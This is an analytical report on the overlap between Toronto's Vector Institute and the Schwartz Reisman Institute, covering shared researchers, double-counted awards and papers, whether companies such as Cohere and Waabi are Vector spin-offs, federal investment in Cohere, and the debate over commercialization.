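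The current plan, for 2025 to 2028, concentrates on safe AI systems, data integrity and technology's effects on society. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Happening* lists a seminar series, 15 graduate fellows for 2026–27 and a working group on human rights. Kaitlyn Regehr, SRI's first Global Fellow, will lead a large project on public understanding of AI, with a focus on children. SRI also sent Ottawa nine recommendations on AI transparency, drawing on 20 researchers in fields from computer science to psychology.

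| | Vector | SRI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Independent non-profit | Part of the University of Toronto |
| Who decides | Volunteer board | Council of Deans |
| Main work | Machine learning and its use by companies and hospitals | Technology and society, across computing, law, policy, social science and philosophy |
| Awards to graduate students | 120 scholarships of $17,500 (2025–26) | 15 fellowships of $7,500 (2026–27) |

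The two institutes also measure their success differently. Vector counts papers, graduates, jobs and companies in its annual report. In its 2021 plan, SRI set out to count the new ways of governing AI that governments, companies or charities had tried because of its work. This is closer to SRI's purpose but much harder to measure, since many people influence a policy and few governments say whose idea it was.

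Vector's subjects overlap with those of the University of Toronto's *Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI)*. Vector's engineers built HumaniBench, a test of whether AI systems show fairness, empathy and ethical reasoning, which would fit SRI's purpose just as well. SRI's subjects also include safe and aligned AI. The institutes differ more clearly in whom they mainly serve. Vector helps organizations use AI, while SRI is more concerned with what rules those organizations should follow.

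### Four professors with three affiliations

Vector and SRI are linked mostly through people. Four of Vector's safety researchers also hold posts at SRI and the university.

| Researcher | University of Toronto | Vector | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolas Papernot | Engineering, computer science and law | Faculty member and Canada CIFAR AI Chair | Faculty affiliate |
| Roger Grosse | Computer science | Founding member and Canada CIFAR AI Chair | Schwartz Reisman Chair, 2024–29 |
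| David Duvenaud | Computer science | Founding member and Canada CIFAR AI Chair | Schwartz Reisman Chair, 2024–29 |
| Sheila McIlraith | Computer science | Faculty member and Canada CIFAR AI Chair | Associate director and research lead |

Several institutions can take credit for the same person, as they can with McIlraith. The university employs her, and CIFAR funds her project on readable rules for AI agents. Vector counts her among nine members of its community who joined CIFAR's safety programme, and SRI lists her seat on the federal safety institute's research council. In 2025 she also won an AI2050 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder. Vector and SRI both correctly list the fellowship, so a reader who added up their awards would count it twice.

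The same problem affects papers. The Vector Institute's *Vector researchers advance generative AI, responsible AI, and scientific discovery at ICML* (2026) counts 73 papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning, held in Seoul in July. The Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) counts 24 papers at the same conference, plus seven position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a result. Without the position papers, the two totals add up to 97. The number of different papers could be as low as 73 if every SRI paper also had a Vector author, in which case the sum would be too high by a third.

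SRI has a particular reason to count papers and grants broadly. Its agreement with its donors set a target of 50 papers and one book a year from affiliated scholars within three years. At least ten of the papers had to be collaborations between a scientist and someone from the social sciences or humanities. The agreement also set a target for outside grants, rising to $2 million a year by the tenth year. A paper or grant on technology and society can count towards these targets even if the professor did the work mainly at Vector.

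CIFAR chairs have the same ambiguity. U of T News' *U of T researchers named new CIFAR chairs in artificial intelligence* presented four new appointments as the university's, while noting that all four were associated with Vector. CIFAR lists Michael Brudno under the University Health Network, the university and Vector. Counts like these show who belongs to an institute, but not how much of the work depended on it. Vector's scholarships and computing time are better evidence of its contribution, because Vector can show exactly what it provided.

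In November 2025 the Schwartz Reisman Institute (2025) wrote that Prime Minister Mark Carney had visited the University of Toronto and met researchers from Vector and SRI. Vector's annual report describes a visit by Carney to Vector, which appears to be the same occasion. Both descriptions make sense, since Vector's offices are on the university's campus.

### Shared expertise and unclear responsibility

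The overlap is useful when a question is both technical and social. Ashton Anderson, a computer scientist and Vector affiliate, and Karina Vold, a philosopher, are both research leads at SRI. With Louis Tay of Purdue University, they lead a three-year, US$3.6-million project on whether AI systems could support people's long-term well-being. Many products aim instead to satisfy the user in the moment. The project requires expertise in both how AI systems behave and what well-being means. SRI gave Anderson and Vold a shared institution, and Vector also gives Anderson access to its computers and engineers.

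Papernot's proposal that universities test AI models needs the same mixture of expertise, but responsibility for the tests would be unclear. SRI publicized the proposal as the view of a "U of T researcher". Vector has engineers who could run the tests, but its sponsor Google makes some of the models. The university would look more independent, though it might need Vector's staff and computers. A testing centre would therefore need one body that was clearly responsible for its results.

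Besides his three Toronto affiliations, Grosse is on the technical staff of Anthropic's alignment team, and Duvenaud recently finished a long sabbatical there. SRI discloses both facts. This experience gives them knowledge of commercial models that few academics have, but either would have a conflict of interest in judging Anthropic's models for the public. The university, as their employer, is best placed to set limits, but Vector or SRI could just as easily run the evaluation.

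Lie and Duvenaud sit on an AI safety advisory group at the federal industry department, and SRI also answers federal consultations under its own name. If the federal government gets similar advice from the university, Vector, SRI and its own advisory group, that advice may come from some of the same people.

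## Layer 6, Cohere and the question of what counts as a Vector spin-off

Several people connected to Vector have started companies, and Vector often gets some of the credit. Balakrishnan writes of companies that "have spun out of the institute" and discusses two: Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks. Strictly, a spin-off is a company built on an institution's research or intellectual property, not merely one whose founders studied or worked there. The difference matters because Vector claims to own whatever intellectual property people create there. A true spin-off would normally need a licence from Vector, which could ask for fees or shares.

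By this test, none of the four best-known companies around Vector is clearly a spin-off.

| Company | Business | Start | Founders' tie to Vector | Spin-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | Prediction and recommendation software | Before Vector opened | Jordan Jacobs and Tomi Poutanen co-founded Vector | No |
| Deep Genomics | Drug discovery | Before Vector opened | Brendan Frey co-founded Vector | No |
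| Cohere | Language models for businesses | 2019 | Aidan Gomez spent much of his time at Vector as a student | Probably not |
| Waabi | Self-driving trucks | 2021 | Raquel Urtasun co-founded Vector | Unproven |

### Layer 6 and Radical Ventures

Jacobs and Poutanen were building Layer 6 while they helped set up Vector. Poutanen had studied with Hinton and had sold companies to Microsoft and Yahoo. In October 2016 he gave a talk on how neural networks could improve recommendation engines, such as those that suggest jobs on recruiting websites. Ed Clark, the former TD chief executive who became Vector's first chair, was in the audience. One more meeting convinced Clark, and within a week Jacobs was making the case to the Ontario government for an institute.

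TD bought Layer 6 in January 2018, ten months after Vector opened, and did not disclose the price. Layer 6 became the bank's AI research centre, and Poutanen served as TD's chief AI officer. Although the connection with Clark invites suspicion, he had retired from TD in 2014, and Balakrishnan does not report that he played any part in the purchase. TD was also short of AI specialists, which gave it an obvious reason to buy a whole team.

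Both companies were founding sponsors of Vector, which lists TD at the highest level, Platinum, and Layer 6 at the lowest, Bronze. Bronze sponsors at first paid Vector every year, but in 2018 Vector switched them to one-year agreements to provide services such as technical presentations. Layer 6 therefore helped pay for Vector's start and can't have grown out of its research.

Jacobs and Poutanen also co-founded Radical Ventures, a Toronto venture capital firm that invests in AI companies around the world. Radical is the main financial link between Vector's founders and later companies. *Cohere raises US$500M at US$6.8B valuation* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Radical began working with Cohere's founders before they had incorporated and wrote the company's first cheque. Radical also backed Waabi's first major funding round, alongside Hinton and Sanja Fidler. Hinton and Urtasun invested their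 own money in Cohere.

None of this makes Vector an investor. If Cohere or Waabi does well, the profit goes to Radical and the individuals who bought shares, while Vector gains mostly in reputation. But the investments add to the possible conflict of interest in Vector's 2025 evaluation of language models, which included a Cohere model, because two of Vector's co-founders had invested in Cohere. Listing such investments next to Vector's evaluations would help.

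### Where Cohere came from

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in September 2019. The University of Toronto's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni* notes that all three had studied computer science at the university. Gomez was one of the youngest students Hinton ever taught, and Frosst worked with Hinton at Google's Toronto lab.

The company's basic technology came from Google. Gomez was an intern there when he and seven others wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The paper introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind almost all large language models, including Cohere's. Google published the design, and OpenAI and many other companies also built on it.

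Vector's contribution was less direct. Gomez told Balakrishnan that he spent as much time at Vector as he could as an undergraduate, and joked that Cohere owed its success to late nights at the institute's coffee machine and chicken wings from a nearby hospital cafeteria. He later went to Oxford, where he watched Vector draw professors and students back to Toronto. He returned to work on Cohere with his former colleagues because the city had become "extremely competitive with London".

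This is a friendly account from a founder whose investors include Vector co-founders, but it is specific and fits Vector's original purpose. Gomez came back to Toronto, and by 2022 more than half of his company's staff worked there. Cohere is therefore good evidence that Vector helped keep people in the city, though it does little to show that Vector turns its own research into products.

### Federal money for Cohere

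The federal government has supported Cohere in several ways.

| Date | Support | Form |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Up to $240 million | Contribution to a $725-million computing project |
| August 2025 | No sum | Non-binding agreement to test Cohere's products in government |
| September 2025 | Share of a US$100-million round | Investment by the Business Development Bank of Canada |
| October 2026 | Up to $1.6 billion | Purchase of shares |

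The Government of Canada (2025) presented the first sum as a way to bring computing capacity to Canada. According to *Strategic Response Fund*, a notice from the federal industry department (ISED), Cohere is the main tenant of a data centre that the American company CoreWeave is building in Cambridge, Ontario. An opposition MP called the money a handout to CoreWeave in an exchange published on openparliament.ca. That goes too far, since Cohere gets computing power in return. But the money came from a programme for "sovereign" computing, meant to reduce Canada's dependence on foreign suppliers, so an American firm is an awkward choice.

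Cohere also wanted the government as a customer. According to the lobbying registry, its representatives had contacted federal officials 45 times in 2025 by mid-September, including 14 times about procurement (Hemmadi, 2025, *Cohere is going big in Ottawa as government attempts major AI push*). The Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, had a contract with the company. Gomez said in July 2025 that the public sector was still not a large part of Cohere's business.

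The government's financial interest became far larger on October 29, 2026, when Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Ottawa would buy up to $1.6 billion of Cohere's shares. The purchase is part of a funding round in which Cohere is seeking $7 billion at a valuation of $35.7 billion. Cohere (2026) announced only an initial close that day, so it had not yet raised the full amount. The other investors include Nvidia, Bell and the German retail group Schwarz, which leads the round.

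Dina (2026) confirms in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that both the target and the valuation are in Canadian dollars, whereas Cohere's September 2025 valuation of 7 billion was in US dollars. Chang (2026) converts $1.6 billion to about US$1.14 billion in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*. At that rate, Cohere is now worth about US$25 billion, which is about three and a half times its value a year earlier, not five times as the unconverted figures would suggest.

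According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere promised in return for the investment to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030, spend at least $1.7 billion on additional computing there, keep its headquarters in the country and invest in Canadian research partnerships. The government will pay in stages, with regular reporting on Cohere's progress.

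### The Conservatives' challenge

Conservative MPs asked why Cohere needed public money when it could attract billions from private investors. Adam Chambers argued that if the terms were good enough for taxpayers, they should also have attracted enough private capital, for instance from Canada's large pension funds. Leslyn Lewis, the party's AI critic, asked how much of Cohere Canadians would own, and what would happen if someone bought the company or it broke its promises. McIntyre (2026) reported in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* that the federal corporation that negotiated the deal declined to disclose the terms.

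By a rough estimate, the full $1.6 billion would buy about 4.5% of Cohere if the valuation includes the new money, and about 3.7% if it doesn't. Either stake is too small to control the company, so the government's influence depends mainly on its contract.

In *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*, Nichols (2026) reported that the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, also expects the state to play a larger part in creating national champions. Chambers's argument is strong if the investment is purely commercial, as the government says. The better defence of the investment is that Ottawa is also buying things a pension fund wouldn't ask for, such as a Canadian headquarters. But then much of what taxpayers are paying for is guarantees, which outsiders can't judge while the terms stay secret. Paying in stages gives the government some power over Cohere,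 but only until the last payment.

MPs also questioned Patrick Pichette, a former partner at Inovia Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in Cohere. Pichette joined Cohere's board in 2025 and urged Ottawa that November to declare the company a national champion. In September 2026 Carney chose him to run Digital Transformation Canada, a new agency that is supposed to use federal purchasing to help Canadian technology companies. Pichette told MPs that he had left Cohere's board, that another official would handle any business with the company, and that he had known about the investment talks before taking the job (McIntyre (2026), in *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*). Having another official handle Cohere's business addresses the most obvious conflict, but it is less effective for general purchasing rules, which could favour Cohere without naming it.

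The $1.6 billion is about 43 times Vector's annual revenue and more than three times what Vector, Mila, Amii and CIFAR together requested in 2025. Vector has no announced role in the deal, though the research partnerships Cohere has promised could bring it some work.

### Cohere's agreements with the university and Mila

Cohere has made separate agreements with two of Vector's closest partners. In July 2026 it signed a multi-year partnership with the University of Toronto, which will use Cohere's North software in a new AI platform for the whole university. North runs AI agents that can search for information across the university's systems and help with complex tasks, and the university keeps control of sensitive data. The agreement makes the university a customer of a company that its former students founded, and Cohere (2026) called the agreement a homecoming.

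The agreement with Mila is for research. In May 2026 the two announced plans to study how well AI models handle Quebec French and its cultural setting, and to develop better tests of this. Mila (2026) says the work "may include" several approaches, so the plans were still at an early stage. The subject is close to that of the CIFAR-funded project in which Vered Shwartz of Vector and Siva Reddy of Mila are testing language models across cultures.

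Cohere's link to Vector differs again because Cohere is one of its sponsors, so Cohere's most important partnerships don't depend on institutional loyalties. Carney even announced Canada's investment in the Toronto company at Mila, according to *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (Rieger, 2026). He probably did so because he was hosting a summit with the European Union at the time.

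### "ROI, not AGI"

Frosst has summed up Cohere's approach as "ROI, not AGI", or return on investment rather than artificial general intelligence (here, AI that is smarter than people). He said he wanted the technology to be useful now. Hinton, an early investor in Cohere, has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The University of Toronto's *Meet the Moment* mentions this warning in a somewhat proud tone.

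The two men do not flatly contradict each other. Hinton had invested by 2022, before he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He may also have seen a company that sells office software to banks as a safer investment than one trying to build superhuman AI.

But Frosst's motto describes what Cohere wants to sell and doesn't limit what the company's models can do. Businesses will pay more for agents that can complete long tasks without help, but that ability also makes agents harder to control. The federal government expects its money to help Cohere develop "far more advanced models". In October 2026, the same month that Hinton called for restrictions on models capable of hacking, Cohere bought Aisle, a Czech start-up that uses AI for cybersecurity. Such tools help defenders find and repair flaws, but attackers need much the same skill to find flaws they can exploit.

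In the federal deal, Cohere makes one safety commitment, to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The announcement doesn't set a standard the company's models must meet.

### Waabi, Deep Genomics and the FastLane companies

Waabi has a better claim than Cohere to be a Vector spin-off, because its founder, Urtasun, was one of Vector's leading researchers. But her expertise didn't come from Vector alone, since she had also run Uber's self-driving research lab in Toronto, which she persuaded Uber to put next to the institute. Urtasun told Balakrishnan that Vector often came up when she sought Canadian investors for Waabi, which suggests that Vector's name helped her raise money. Balakrishnan doesn't report that Waabi uses anything Vector owns.

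Deep Genomics is a simpler case. Frey started it because doctors had detected a genetic condition during his wife's pregnancy. The company uses AI to find harmful mutations and to help scientists decide which treatments to test in the laboratory. Like Layer 6, it was a founding sponsor of Vector. It later raised US$180 million in a round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank.

Vector's FastLane programme gives existing small companies training and advice on subjects such as commercializing intellectual property. In June 2026 Vector introduced Carney to three of them: KiwiCharge, which charges electric cars; Verto Health, which works with medical data; and GSTS, which tracks ships. Vector called them "some of Vector's amazing FastLane startup companies", which could suggest that it had created them. The number of start-ups in FastLane shows how many firms Vector reaches, not how many it has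 spun off.

### The dispute over commercialization

Jim Hinton, the lawyer who called Vector a publicly funded lab for foreign technology giants, based part of his case on an analysis of patents filed by Vector's researchers since 2017. He concluded in 2022 that, in terms of intellectual property, Vector had a "non-existent impact on commercialization". He wanted Canada to "stop feeding the lions", meaning companies such as Google and Samsung, and to help young Canadian firms grow instead.

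The national figures in Balakrishnan's article give his worry some support. Between 1998 and 2017, Canadian researchers and institutions patented 1,516 of the world's 85,144 AI inventions, or 1.8%. In the year to March 2022, researchers across Canada filed 66 AI-related patents, up from 41 a year earlier. These numbers are low for a country with such prominent AI scientists. But they don't measure Vector's contribution, and Vector didn't exist for nearly all of the first period.

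Vector denied that sponsors get any rights to its inventions and replied that its agreement with Uber had ended when Uber closed its Canadian research operations. It had also said that AI can be hard to patent because much of it consists of mathematical formulas, which the law doesn't protect. This is a fair point, and patent counts also miss open software and the skills that graduates take to Canadian employers. But they miss the loss that most concerned Jim Hinton too, because a graduate can take the same skills to Google without anyone filing a patent.

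The list of sponsors only partly supports his criticism. Seven of the nine founding Platinum sponsors are Canadian, and the other two are Google and Nvidia. Vector helped one of the seven, the Bank of Montreal, use AI to scan financial news for signs of market sentiment. Canadian companies did benefit from their sponsorship, though this doesn't show whether they gained as much as Google or Nvidia.

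The institutes have since accepted part of the criticism. Hemmadi reported that in their 2025 proposal to the AI minister, they wrote that weak commercialization and foreign competition had led researchers, ideas and "potential ventures" to move abroad. They were asking for money, so they had a reason to stress the problem, but the admission also reflected badly on their own programmes.

More recent figures measure jobs and economic output. In evidence published by the House of Commons of Canada, a government speaker cited a study by Vector and Deloitte, one of Vector's founding sponsors. It found that AI contributes about $100 billion to the economy and that Ontario gained more than 17,000 AI-related jobs in a year. These figures cover AI as a whole, including the work of foreign companies, so they don't show who benefits from Vector's research. A list of the inventions Vector has licensed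 and the companies that use them would be much more informative.

### Whether Vector takes part in the Venture Scientist Fund

In January 2026, Mila launched the Venture Scientist Fund with Inovia Capital, which is also a major investor in Cohere. The fund is for companies that scientists build on their own research, the type that would count as true spin-offs. It aims to raise US$100 million and invest in at least 55 start-ups.

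Accounts of Vector's role in the fund differ. In January, Hemmadi described the fund as Mila's own. In June, BetaKit called it a national fund, open to start-ups from any of the three institutes, and treated it as part of the commercialization strategy of all three. Both accounts can be right if Mila and Inovia run the fund and Vector companies are eligible for it.

If so, Vector supplies companies but has no evident say in which ones get money. The institutes asked for more control in 2025, when they proposed a federal fund whose investments they would choose themselves. Vector's researchers would still gain a new source of early funding, but they would have to convince a fund set up by a rival institute.
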